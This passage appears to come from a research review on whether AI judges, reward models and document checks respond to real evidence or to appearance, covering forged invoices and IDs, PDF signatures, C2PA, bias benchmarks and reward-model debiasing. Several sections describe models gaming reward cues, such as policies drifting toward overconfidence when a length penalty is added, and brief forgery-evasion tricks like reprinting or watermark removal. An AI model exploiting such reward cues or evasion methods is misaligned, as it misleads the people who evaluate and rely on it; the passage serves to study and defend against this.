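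An issuer can make edits easier to find by adding an invisible watermark before sending a document. *VeriOrigin* (2026) tested this on 100 pages from *AIForge-Doc*. When someone altered a watermarked page, the system located the edit with an F1 of 0.955. After light JPEG compression (quality 90 out of 100), the score fell to 0.319. The method also doesn't work on the many documents issued without a watermark.

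### Identity documents

Passports and identity cards are harder to imitate than receipts because they have physical security features. In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) tested whether publicly available image generators could produce convincing forgeries. The generators reproduced the general look of the documents but not their materials, manufacturing details or security features. The images also had unstable lettering and overly smooth textures. Vinogradov concluded that people may be overestimating the risk of forgeries that could withstand forensic examination.

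This helps a border officer who can hold the card, tilt it and put it under ultraviolet light. A company that accepts a photograph through a website has much less to examine, because a photograph taken in ordinary light may not show those features even when the card is genuine. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of attacks on identity documents, notes that forgers can also hide some traces of AI editing with high-quality reprinting and lamination. Vinogradov tested generators available by January 2026, and newer ones may produce fewer visible faults, but an image generator still cannot add a hologram to a plastic card.

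### Three questions about one expense claim

Suppose an employee claims $412 for two nights in a hotel on a work trip and attaches an image of the invoice. Whoever decides the claim, whether a person or an AI agent, faces three separate questions. Was the image altered? Who issued the document? Is its content true? The answers can come apart:

| What the employee sends | Was the image altered? | Did the hotel issue it? | Did the stay cost $412? |
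|---|---|---|---|
| The hotel's invoice with a card number blacked out | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A screenshot of the hotel's website, with the price changed in the browser first | No | No | No |
| A generated invoice to replace one lost after a real stay | Generated from scratch | No | Yes |
| An invoice that a friend at the hotel inflated | No | Yes | No |

A detector addresses only the first question. Suppose 5% of claims contain a generated invoice, and the company's detector performs as Gemini 2.5 Flash did on receipts. A flag would raise the probability that the invoice is generated from 5% to 65%, so about a third of flagged invoices would be genuine. Without a flag, the probability would fall to about 1%. But if the employee had altered one number on a real invoice, the verdict of a judge that performed as GPT-4o did on such edits would provide almost no information.

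The hotel's logo and address do little to answer the second question. Logos sway vision-language models, but anyone can copy one. The company needs an authenticated channel, such as a signed file or confirmation from the hotel's own records.

Even proof that the hotel issued the invoice doesn't show that the company should reimburse the employee. A card statement could confirm that the employee paid $412, and the hotel's booking record could confirm the two nights. The company must then check its own records, because the image can't show whether it approved the trip or whether the employee has already claimed the money.

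### Digital signatures on PDFs

If the hotel sends its invoice as a signed PDF, the company can check who issued it and whether anyone has changed it since:

1. The hotel's software calculates a hash, a short code that depends on the exact contents of the file.
2. The software signs the hash with a private key, a secret number that only the hotel holds, and stores the signature in the PDF.
3. The company's software calculates the hash again and uses the hotel's public key to check that the signature matches. If someone has changed the signed contents, the check fails.
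4. The software checks the certificate that links the public key to the hotel, including who vouched for it and whether they have since withdrawn it.

The last step matters because a forger can also sign an invoice, using a certificate issued in another name. A picture of a signature or a green tick on the page proves nothing, because the evidence is in the file's data.

Ren and colleagues cite research on "shadow attacks", in which a forger hides content in a PDF before someone signs it and reveals it afterwards. The company's software therefore has to check that the visible page is the one the hotel signed. A printout or screenshot of the invoice does not carry the signature.

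Many genuine invoices never had a signature. If 2% of genuine hotel invoices carry a valid signature and no forged ones do, a missing signature multiplies the odds of forgery by only 100 ÷ 98 = 1.02. Rejecting every unsigned invoice would mean rejecting 98% of the genuine ones. But if this hotel signs every invoice, an unsigned original file in its name is strong evidence of forgery.

A valid signature does not make the contents true. The invoice that the employee's friend inflated would pass all four steps.

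### Content Credentials

Content Credentials apply a similar method to photographs and other media, under an open standard called C2PA. When a supported camera or editing program creates a file, it can attach a signed record of how it did so. A program that later edits the file can add its own entry. The recipient checks that the signatures are valid, that the record belongs to the file, and that the signer is trustworthy.

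A valid record showing that an image generator made the hotel invoice would be strong evidence against the claim. A missing record is much weaker evidence, because many genuine photographs never had one. Wu, Li and colleagues explain that platforms can also strip the record when they compress or convert an image, and that taking a screenshot can remove it.

Some generators also put an invisible watermark in the pixels, which can survive when the attached record is lost. In July 2026, Google's watermark detector helped debunk a fake photograph of a senator in hospital. But a detector recognises only images from generators that use its watermark, and researchers have shown that attackers can remove watermarks, so the absence of a watermark is not evidence that a camera took the picture.

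Content Credentials record how a file was made, not whether what it shows is genuine. If the employee printed a forged invoice and photographed it with a supported camera, the credentials would correctly record that the image was a photograph, but the invoice would still be forged. Accurately labelling content as AI-generated does not make it true either. Wu, Li and colleagues describe a fabricated video of a bridge collapsing in Chongqing that carried an AI label. The authorities still detained the person who published it, because it was a false report of an emergency.

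### Asking the issuer

A company can verify a hotel invoice by asking the hotel, even when the invoice has no signature or credentials. The company should find the hotel's contact details independently, because a forger can print a false telephone number on the invoice. It should then give the hotel the invoice number and ask for the guest's name, the dates and the amount paid, not only whether the invoice is genuine. Comparing these details with the expense claim would expose a forgery that uses a real invoice number with a different amount.

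Sometimes the company already holds the best record. If a customer requests a refund and sends a screenshot of a payment, the company can look for the payment in its own accounts. Staff can use the screenshot to help find the payment, but they don't need to accept it as proof.

These queries take time, and hotels may refuse to discuss a guest. Official records can be incomplete, so a missing entry does not always mean a document is false. A correct answer can go out of date if the hotel refunds the stay the next day. If the employee's friend entered the inflated price in the hotel's system, the hotel will confirm it. The employee's card statement would be a better check, because the friend does not control it.

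### Agents that act only on certified facts

An agent that can run all these checks might still skip them and pay because an invoice looks convincing. Developers can prevent this by having a separate program approve the payments the model proposes.

They first list the facts that must hold before the agent can pay. For each one, a separate checker with a narrow task looks for evidence and issues a certificate, a record of what it confirmed and where. A fixed program then compares the certificates with the list. If one is missing or contradicts the proposed payment, the program blocks it, however confident the model's explanation sounds. For the hotel claim, the list might be:

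| Fact required before payment | Where the checker looks |
|---|---|
| The hotel received $412 for this invoice | The hotel's records or the employee's card statement |
| The dates match an approved trip | The company's travel records |
| Nobody has already claimed this invoice | The company's expense records |
| The money will go to the employee's own account | The payroll system |

A fake invoice could still mislead the model, but the model's belief would no longer be enough to release the money.

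Each certificate is only as reliable as the check behind it. If the first checker only read the total from the image, it would certify that the image displays "$412", not that the hotel received $412, and the program would pay a forged claim with every certificate in place. Developers can also leave a necessary fact off the list. This list does not include whether the hotel later refunded the stay, so the program would not reject a claim for a booking that was cancelled and refunded.

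Some honest employees will have no record that a checker can reach, perhaps because they paid cash at a small guesthouse. The program would block their claims along with the forged ones, so the company needs a person who can look for other evidence, for example by calling the owner or a colleague who was on the trip.

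## Testing whether a judge responds to evidence or appearance

Anyone who plans to rely on a judge can first test how far its verdicts depend on content and how far on appearance. The test crosses the two, so that every combination of sound or unsound content with plain or styled presentation occurs equally often:

1. For each question, write a sound answer and an unsound one that differ in a single fact or step. Settle which is sound without a language model, for example by running the code or asking a specialist.
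2. Copy both answers and add the cue, such as a journal reference, without changing anything else. Each question now has four versions.
3. Show the judge each version in a separate conversation and record whether it accepts the answer.
4. If the judge compares two answers instead, show every pair in both orders.
5. Run some prompts twice without changes, to see how many verdicts differ by chance.

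AuthorityBench has a similar design, testing every combination of true or false claims and real or fabricated citations. Asking the judge what influenced it can't replace these tests, because a judge can fail to mention a label that changes many of its verdicts, giving a cue acknowledgment rate of zero.

The fourth step matters more for some judges than for others. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that reversing the order of two answers changed 32% of verdicts from the small Qwen3-1.7B and 12% to 15% of those from the stronger MiniMax models. In *BabelJudge* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B gave consistent verdicts across both orders in only 48% of Swahili comparisons. By contrast, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found very little position bias in three Anthropic judges.

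### Varying the real source separately from its appearance

Most pages with a hospital's letterhead come from the hospital, so a judge that responds only to the letterhead can seem to respond to the source. To separate the two, a test needs notes that the hospital issued and notes that it did not, each shown with and without the letterhead. The judge also needs an authenticated way to check the source, such as querying the hospital's records.

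When asked who issued a note, the judge should follow the records in all four cases. If the letterhead still changes its answer, the judge has made a mistake, whereas a changed answer in an ordinary matched pair is not always a mistake. Using both sound and unsound advice in each of the four cases gives eight versions. The judge should reject the unsound advice about cold milk even when the records confirm that the hospital gave it.

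*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) uses a simpler design to separate a summary's real source from its label. Judges compare a language model's summary with one from an older method. The labels are hidden, correct, swapped, replaced by credible-looking badges that carry no information, or swapped at first and then corrected. Comparing judgments made under correct and swapped labels shows how much the label matters when the text stays the same.

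### A worked example

Suppose the first test produces these acceptance rates, which are invented:

| | Plain | Styled | Effect of the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answers | 80% | 88% | +8 points |
| Unsound answers | 20% | 44% | +24 points |
| Gap between sound and unsound | 60 points | 44 points | |

The two average effects are

content effect = (60 + 44) ÷ 2 = 52 points

cue effect = (8 + 24) ÷ 2 = 16 points

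This judge depends much more on content than on the cue. But the cue raises acceptance of unsound answers by 24 points and of sound answers by only 8, so the gap between them falls from 60 to 44 points. Acceptance also becomes weaker evidence that an answer is sound, because its likelihood ratio drops from 80 ÷ 20 = 4 to 88 ÷ 44 = 2.

A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a cue affects a judge. Suppose a test has equal numbers of sound and unsound answers, and half of each are styled. A judge that is right on 80% of the plain answers and 72% of the styled ones scores 76% overall. A judge unaffected by styling could also score 76%, by accepting 76% of sound answers and 24% of unsound ones in both styles.

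Even comparing accuracy with and without the cue can fail. If three-quarters of the answers are sound, the result is

plain answers: 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 80% = 80%

styled answers: 0.75 × 88% + 0.25 × 56% = 80%

Accuracy has not changed, although the judge now accepts more than twice as many unsound answers.

Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no decisions, separates how well a judge distinguishes sound answers from unsound ones from how readily it accepts answers in general. Under the theory's usual assumptions, if the cue had only made this judge more lenient, it would accept about 31% of unsound answers when accepting 88% of sound ones. It actually accepts 44% of unsound answers, so the cue has also made it worse at telling the two apart.

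The test needs a fair number of questions. With 100 answers in each of the four groups, the margin of error on the average cue effect is about 8 points, but on the narrowing of the gap it is about 16, as large as the narrowing itself. With 400 answers in each group, both margins halve. (These figures treat the four groups as independent. Matching usually makes the margins smaller.)

### Fourteen judges that became more lenient

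In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a large shift in models' judgments that accuracy did not reveal. They showed 14 vision-language models an image, a question and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. Some answers, both right and wrong, came with an explanation that another model had written to support them.

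Explanations lowered the judges' average accuracy by less than 2 points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. But the share of wrong answers that the judges rejected fell from 42.4% to about 29%. The share of correct answers they rejected also fell, from 23.3% to about 12%, which nearly offset the effect on accuracy. Gemma 3 27B became more accurate even though the share of wrong answers it rejected fell by 8 to 10 points. On average, the judges became more lenient, with no clear change in how well they told right answers from wrong ones.

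Two controls suggest that extra text alone was not the cause. Generic explanations with no relevant content made the judges slightly stricter, and explanations taken from other questions made all 14 stricter, most by a wide margin. But an explanation that fits the answer can also provide evidence, for example by pointing out something in the image that the judge missed. These judges answered only 52% of the questions correctly themselves, so some deference would be reasonable. Deference is harder to defend on a set of easier questions, where they answered 93% correctly but persuasive explanations still cut the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

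Extra detail could also make a judge less lenient. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) hypothesizes that a judge given a longer record of how a task was done may reject sound work more often because it has more to verify.

### Changes that a judge should notice

A good judge needs more than low bias, because a judge that gave every answer the same verdict would pass any test for bias towards appearances. *Reliability without Validity* found almost no preference for longer answers in any of 21 judges, though it tested them with only one set of instructions. This result does not show that the judges noticed errors.

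*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges ignore changes in appearance and notice changes in substance. Seven judges graded whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Some edits changed only a claim's register, word order or format. Others made the claim stronger, for example by extending a result from one river basin to all basins. The team set each judge's cut-off so that at least 90% of the harmless edits left its verdict unchanged. Otherwise, a judge whose verdicts changed erratically could seem to be detecting the stronger claims.

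On average, the seven judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed them after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them. They missed 79% of the edits that removed a hedge such as "may". Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of the judges, missed 44% of the edits that should have changed its verdict. The judges were mostly small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones might do better.

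### Replaced internet standards and a faulty record

The documents a judge is given may also conflict with an official-looking record about them. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tests this with RFCs, which are internet standards and related technical documents. The publisher's index lists which RFCs have been replaced by newer ones, so no one had to label the answers.

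For example, RFC 6342 replaced RFC 6312 in August 2011, a month after RFC 6312 was published under the same title. The judge is given a question asking which document specifies their subject as of October 2026, and an answer citing RFC 6312. It should object that RFC 6312 is no longer in force.

The team chose 48 replacements and wrote four answers for each. Only the first is wrong:

| What the answer cites | What kind of faulty judge it exposes |
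|---|---|
| A replaced document | One that misses replacements |
| The newer document that replaced it | One that objects to everything |
| The old document, for a date before its replacement existed | One that objects to anything old |
| A different old document that a newer one updated but did not replace | One that objects whenever something newer exists |

In a pilot study, the answers about an earlier date revealed that Qwen 2.5 32B raised many false alarms. It caught 42 of the 48 replaced documents, but it also objected to 43 of the 48 answers that were correct on the date in question. Adding two worked examples to its instructions cut these false alarms to 5. The four judges in the main study raised at most 3.

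#### What counts as catching the error

Judges had to choose a reason from a short list for each objection, and an objection counted as catching the error only if the chosen reason was that the cited document had been replaced. In the pilot, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to all 24 wrong answers when it saw only the citation, but it chose that reason for only 11.

A judge's reasons also matter when the answer it is judging is correct. Given both texts, Claude Opus 4.5 objected to 19 of the 48 answers that cited the newer document, but never because it thought the document was out of date. Counting every objection as a false alarm would have made the model look much worse at checking dates than it was.

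A judge's stated reason shows which problem it reported, but not how it reached that conclusion. When the judges had only the texts, every update they mistook for a replacement had a title nearly identical to the older document's. Gemma 4 26B identified 29 of 33 replacements with similar titles but only 2 of 15 with different ones. It may have relied on the similarity of titles, which is often good evidence of replacement among RFCs but might not be among contracts.

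#### Removing links from the record

In every main condition, the judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, without any sentences that announced the replacement. In some conditions they also saw a line from the official record. When this line was correct, they caught 47 or 48 of the 48 replaced documents. A lookup program with no language model would catch all 48, so a test with a correct record cannot show what the judge adds.

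Shah and colleagues then removed half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. A lookup would catch none of them. The table shows how many of these the judges caught, and how many of the 48 updated documents they wrongly called replaced or not yet published.

| Judge | Caught: texts only | Caught: faulty record | Caught: faulty record with warning | False alarms: texts only | False alarms: faulty record | False alarms: faulty record with warning |
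|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 | 22 | 6 of 48 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 | 23 | 8 of 48 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 | 17 | 9 of 48 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 | 5 | 6 of 48 | 0 | 1 |

Gemini caught 23 of the 24 from the texts alone but only 1 when the faulty record was present, although it still had both texts. The judges passed nearly all the answers they missed without any objection. Even when the record's line truthfully said "no replacement recorded" instead of "in force", Gemini caught only 6 and GPT-5.5 caught only 10.

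Trusting the record may have been reasonable. Nothing suggested that it was incomplete, and following it removed most false alarms about updated documents. The judges also responded to information about the record's quality. When the same line appeared as an unverified note from an automated tagger, Gemini caught 18 of the 24 and GPT-5.5 caught them all.

Warning the judges that the record omitted some replacements restored most of the lost catches for every judge except Gemma, but the false alarms returned too. A careful judge would raise some extra false alarms after such a warning, because it makes every "in force" line weaker evidence. Shah and colleagues argue that a judge weighing the record against the texts would have had no reason to flag more of the updated documents, because the record was right about those, but the judge could not know which lines were right. Whether the warning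 is worthwhile depends on how often the record is wrong and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

The list of permitted reasons may partly explain the missing objections. When the team added a reason for conflicts between the record and the texts, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 wrong answers. Gemini had apparently detected many of the conflicts before but had no suitable way to report them. GPT-5.5 used the new reason twice, Gemma three times and Claude never.

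All four judges also lost catches when the team removed a second random selection of links, half of which were also in the first. Together the two selections covered only 36 replacements, too few to rank the judges. In the pilot, with a different selection, Claude had lost just 1 of 11 catches. Gaps in real records tend to occur in particular places, such as recent amendments. The judges also saw abstracts instead of full documents.

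### What JudgeBiasBench covers and omits

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of cues with JudgeBiasBench, which has 4,504 comparisons and 12 types of bias. Seven concern an answer's style: length, references, formatting, confidence, flattery, emotional tone and specific detail. The others are answer order, a claim about majority opinion, a phrase between the answers that suggests second thoughts, and the author's stated gender or race.

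The team started with pairs of answers that people had already ranked. For the seven style biases, a language model added the feature to the worse answer and weakened it in the better one. The score counts how often this misled the judge:

bias sensitivity = verdicts that changed from right to wrong ÷ verdicts that were right at first

Among 18 judges, overall scores ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus 7B, a small model trained specifically for judging. For references alone, the same two models scored 3.1% and 62.5%. Accuracy on the original pairs predicted robustness poorly. Two reward models were both about 83% accurate, but their sensitivities were 11.4% and 23.3%.

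The benchmark's style tests always favour the worse answer, so quality and cue are not fully crossed. A judge that marked down every answer containing references would therefore look robust, though it would also penalise good answers that contain them.

The score also includes some ordinary inconsistency. Adding the cues changed 384 of Claude's verdicts from right to wrong but 291 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo's changes were much more one-sided, with 1,087 from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right.

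JudgeBiasBench also has no images, letterheads or full forged documents, and it gives judges no way to confirm a source, so it omits much of what matters in judging documents. It can show that an irrelevant reference misleads a judge, but not whether the judge would give proper weight to a genuine one. The judge models tested are also old by current standards.

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) later used the benchmark to report a single accuracy figure for each reward model. That figure does not show which cues misled the model or which mistakes it would have made anyway.

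### Errors that spoil these tests

A model asked to change only the style of a text may also change its meaning. Chen and colleagues had a model pad sentences without changing their claims, but it added phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. In a first batch of 46 rewrites, at least two of the three human annotators thought the claim had changed in 67.4% of cases. Revising the instructions did not solve the problem, but a program that rejected rewrites containing any of a fixed list of such phrases cut the figure to 10.9%. Zhou and colleagues discarded one pair of replies because a request for better formatting had turned a weak reply into a useful guide to debating.

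Some tests use unrealistic labels. Marioriyad and colleagues told judges in a separate sentence that an answer was written "a long time ago (in 1950)". Some items in JudgeBiasBench open with a statement of the author's gender or race, even when the question is about arithmetic. A judge might reasonably treat such an odd statement as a hint about what the tester wants. Marioriyad and colleagues swapped the labels between answers, which controls for answer order but does not make the labels natural. A byline or web address in its usual place would be more realistic, and a neutral label would show how much the presence of any label matters.

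If a language model decides which answers are right, the test may reward a judge for sharing that model's mistakes. JudgeBiasBench used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check its rewritten pairs and kept only those where Gemini still agreed with the original human ranking. Two people later confirmed the ranking in 97 of 100 retained pairs. But the filter would have discarded any pair in which a cue fooled Gemini, so the benchmark may be missing some of the most misleading examples.

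A side study by Shah and colleagues shows how unreliable such labels can be. They used an AI-built answer key for Indian rules on rooftop solar power, and human reviewers reached a different outcome from the key in 18 of 60 cases. The automatic scorer agreed with a person on 70% of replies, short of the planned 95%. The team therefore based none of its main conclusions on this study.

Chen and colleagues trained a simple program to predict the preferred answer in four public benchmarks from surface features such as length and punctuation. The program was right 67.4% of the time on MT-Bench, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement with an answer key that appearance can partly predict is weak evidence that a judge understands the content. The program did worst, at 54.7%, on RM-Bench, where both answers in each pair appear at three levels of style, in every combination.

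RewardBench shows why a partial correction can fail. It made the correct answers no longer than the incorrect ones to stop models from succeeding by choosing the longer answer. As a result, always choosing the shorter answer was right 59.7% of the time.

A judge might be more suspicious of a document that looks like part of an experiment than of the same document in the judge's normal task. Invented company names and near-identical questions could reveal the test. One way to check is to mix test documents with real ones in that normal task and see whether the judge makes the same mistakes as in the experiment.

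A judge may also have seen the answers in training. The RFC index is public, so in the pilot Shah and colleagues hid the document numbers to make it harder for judges to rely on remembering which document replaced which. The three strongest judges still caught 20 to 22 of the 24 wrong answers, compared with 19 to 23 when the numbers were visible. The titles were still visible, so this does not entirely rule out memory.

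## Changing what models rely on through prompts, procedures and training

A judge's verdict should change when the evidence or the real source changes, and stay the same when only the appearance does. Training a judge to ignore every source would meet only the second requirement. The judge would have to guess between two conflicting dates of birth, even if one came from a civil registry and the other from a social media user.

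Another approach estimates each document's credibility from its contents instead of its apparent source. Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, assume that reliable documents resemble one another. They turn each document into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measure the squared distance between every pair. Taking three documents at a time, they estimate how far each is from the unknown truth:

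distance of document 1 from the truth = ½ × (distance 1 to 2 + distance 1 to 3 − distance 2 to 3)

Suppose documents 1 and 2 are 2 units apart, and each is 10 units from document 3. The formula puts documents 1 and 2 at 1 unit from the truth and document 3 at 9 units, so the first two get much more weight. Weighting documents this way raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on one set of questions from 59.7% to 64.3%. But the formula gives the same result if documents 1 and 2 are forgeries and document 3 is genuine. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when more than half of the documents are unreliable. A forger can create that majority by planting several pages that agree.

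### Hiding names and formatting from the judge

Blinding means removing names, logos and formatting before the judge sees an answer, so the judge cannot favour an answer because of the name attached to it. This doesn't require retraining the judge. Blinding suits questions the judge can answer from the content alone, such as whether a program works.

Hiding the source does more harm when the source is part of the evidence, as with the two dates of birth. A company could reduce this harm by giving the content to a judge that can't see the source and checking the issuer separately. Converting an answer to plain text removes headings and tables that readers find useful, and it leaves cues in the wording, such as jargon or a confident tone.

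*Faithful or Fabricated?* shows that blinding does not ensure sound verdicts. In most of its experiments, five small judges compared two summaries that were paraphrases of each other, so a tie was usually the right verdict. With the labels hidden, judges that gave a direct verdict almost never called a tie, although the instructions allowed it. They chose largely arbitrarily, picking each position 45% to 55% of the time.

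### Making the judge set out its evidence first

The same paper proposes a procedure called Proof-Before-Preference, which has three steps:

1. The judge writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support each note. It does not yet say which summary is better.
2. It scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only those notes, which it can no longer change.
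3. It adds up the scores to reach a verdict, and justifies the verdict from the notes.

The table compares this with asking for a direct verdict and with simply telling the judge to consider the four criteria. In the second column of results, judges saw false labels first and then the correct ones. In the third, the researchers padded one summary with redundant text.

| Procedure | Called a tie, labels hidden | Changed verdict after labels were corrected | Extra wins for the padded summary |
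|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | About 0% | 76–85% | 4–11 points |
| Criteria only | 71–84% | 76–82% | 9–14 points |
| Proof-Before-Preference | 82–94% | 5–22% | 0–2 points |

Listing the criteria made the judges more susceptible to padding, perhaps because a longer summary looks more complete. Having to quote evidence before scoring seems to be what protected them.

Some of the stability may come from ties, since a judge that always called a tie would never change its verdict. Ties cannot explain all of it, because judges given only the criteria also called many ties when the labels were hidden, yet still changed most verdicts after the correction. Because the two summaries were nearly equivalent, the experiment cannot show whether the procedure helps a judge find a real difference. Some judges may also have changed their verdicts just because they were asked again, and no condition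 tested this by repeating the question with the same labels.

The procedure requires three steps in sequence, and the paper does not measure the added cost or delay. It also gives no confidence intervals, and the judges had only 7 to 9 billion parameters. The printed prompt shows the judge the labels while it writes its notes, so a label could still influence which passages it quotes. Hiding the labels until the notes are finished would prevent that. Neither the procedure nor hidden labels would expose a forgery like the vending machine's board minutes, because the judge would take its quotes from the forged document.

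### How a few mislabelled pairs bias a reward model

Many reward models output only a number, so developers cannot prompt them to write notes and have to change the training or the model itself. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) first created a bias deliberately, much as Zhang, Xiong and colleagues had done. They started with 71,600 pairs of answers whose quality ratings clearly differed, then added pairs that differed only in formatting and falsely marked the formatted answer as better. Pairs favouring bold text made up 0.7% of the training data, and pairs favouring lists 1.4%.

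A reward model trained in the usual way on this data chose the bold version of an answer 89.0% of the time and the list version 92.5% of the time. So few pairs can have such a large effect because little else in the data counteracts them. Formatting is the only difference within a false pair, so the reward model can fit the label only by adding points for formatting. In the other pairs, a small bonus for bold text helps about as much as it hurts if bold text is equally common in better and worse answers.

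When two answers are otherwise identical, even a tiny bonus for bold text decides which one wins, so these win rates do not show that the reward model would score a bad answer in bold above a good one in plain text.

The remedy adds a small second network during training. This network examines the reward model's internal representation of two answers and tries to tell which one has the unwanted feature. The reward model learns to predict preferences while giving the second network as little information as possible:

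training loss = error in predicting preferences + λ × information about the feature

The number λ sets the balance between the two aims. The second term estimates mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it also captures nonlinear relationships. The reward model calculates its score from the internal representation, so a feature could not affect the score if the representation contained no information about it.

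The corrected model chose the bold version 51.2% of the time and the list version 52.0%, close to the ideal of 50%. Deleting the biased pairs removed the formatting bias about as well (49.0% and 52.5%), but lowered accuracy on all four parts of RewardBench by 3.7 to 7.6 points. Li and colleagues conclude that deletion makes the model worse at judging quality. This is surprising, because the pairs they had added contained no information about quality, and differences between training runs might explain part of the drop. Their own correction raised accuracy on three of the four parts by 6.5 to 8.7 points but lowered it on the fourth from 98.3% to 93.0%.

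The remedy was less effective against length. In a separate experiment, the correlation between an answer's length and its score fell only from 0.533 to 0.468. Some of that correlation may be justified, since longer answers can be better. But the preferred answers in that training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones, so the model did not simply learn from the data that longer is better.

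### Correcting a reward model after training

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) correct a trained reward model without retraining it. They look for neurons, the individual units of the network, whose activity rises or falls with one of five features of an answer: length, paragraphs, words shared with the question, exclamation marks and bold text. When the model scores an answer, they hold these neurons, less than 2% of the total, at their median activity, so the neurons respond the same way to every answer.

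They compared this with two corrections for length alone. One subtracts points for each character, and the other uses locally weighted regression to estimate how much of each score is due to length, then subtracts that amount. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench for two reward models, GRM and FsfairX, when the better answer is more heavily styled and when it is plainer.

| Correction | GRM: styled is better | GRM: plain is better | FsfairX: styled is better | FsfairX: plain is better |
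|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 45.7% | 88.4% | 49.8% |
| Length penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% | 82.4% | 59.6% |
| Regression on length | 69.5% | 67.0% | 59.6% | 80.1% |
| Neuron edit | 86.2% | 47.6% | 89.0% | 49.0% |

Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that the neuron edit avoids the large losses in the "styled is better" columns, but it also changed very little. The gap between GRM's two figures narrowed only from 41 to 39 points, and FsfairX's gap widened slightly. The regression nearly closed GRM's gap but overcorrected FsfairX, which became much more accurate when the plainer answer was better.

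The neuron edit covers five features at once and takes fewer resources to apply than the remedy used by Li and colleagues, but the evidence that it removes a bias is much weaker. The two teams used different reward models and tests, so their figures are not directly comparable. Both methods require someone to name the unwanted features in advance.

### When optimisation moves to another cue

A length correction can also affect other features. When Shinoda and colleagues trained Gemma 2 with the GRM reward model, Gemma's answers contained 0.50 exclamation marks on average. The average rose to 0.66 with the length penalty and to 0.62 with the regression. These are small differences on a small set of questions, but *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives a general reason to expect them.

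Suppose a reward model adds 2 points when an answer includes a cautious sentence, because the answer is longer, but subtracts 1 point because the answer sounds less certain. A model trained to earn high scores will keep the sentence, since the length bonus outweighs the penalty for uncertainty. If the developer removes the bonus but not the penalty, the model will learn to drop the sentence and sound more certain than before.

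Lamparth and colleagues tested a length penalty on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters:

reward = reward model's score − λ × number of tokens ÷ 100

As λ rose from 0 to 8, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens (words or parts of words) to 170, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

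It is less certain that the harm came from a preference for confidence. Accuracy fell much more than confidence rose, and the pressure to be brief may have damaged the answers directly. Lamparth and colleagues distinguish these possibilities by comparing models trained with and without the correction:

| | Other unwanted features unchanged | Another unwanted feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Answers improve | Success | Improvement with a side effect |
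| Answers get worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of test answers can always distinguish these four outcomes, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The outcome depends on which answers the trained model writes, and two models can respond differently to the same corrected reward. The tester therefore has to train a model, or at least use the reward model to pick the best of many answers, and then measure both quality and the other features.

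Lamparth and colleagues found that the regression on length cut the average correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 across a whole test set. But when they compared answers to the same question, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter ones, and in three of them the link with length was stronger than before the correction.

None of the 30 published corrections reviewed had enough evidence to show that it worked. Twelve were reported to improve the trained model's answers, but without results for other unwanted features. Similarly, the 51.2% and 52.0% win rates in the formatting experiment show that the reward model no longer favours formatting in matched pairs, but not how a model trained with it would behave.

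Correcting several features at once might reduce the risk of substitution, but the corrections can weaken each other. Li and colleagues trained a reward model on data in which a flattering phrase often accompanied the preferred answer, then tested it with the phrase added to worse answers. Accuracy was 82.6% with no correction, 88.6% when they corrected for flattery alone, and 84.4% when they also corrected for length.

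Liu and colleagues instead choose corrections for each dataset. Their method, BiasReducer, edits only the last step of a reward model, which turns the internal representation into a score. It estimates which of several named features affect the scores most on a new set of answers, then reduces those features' influence. Across five reward models, average accuracy rose by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points on three benchmarks. The largest gain was on pairs where style conflicts with people's preferences, but accuracy there rose only from 32.8% to 50.8%, about the same as guessing.

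Liu and colleagues also trained models with the edited reward. A small Qwen model's answers averaged 285 words, compared with 331 after training with the original reward. They were also less sycophantic, and another language model rated them slightly higher in quality. This experiment is closer to the test that Lamparth and colleagues recommend, but the main results do not include stated confidence, the feature that rose under the length penalty.

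### What a trust label should affect

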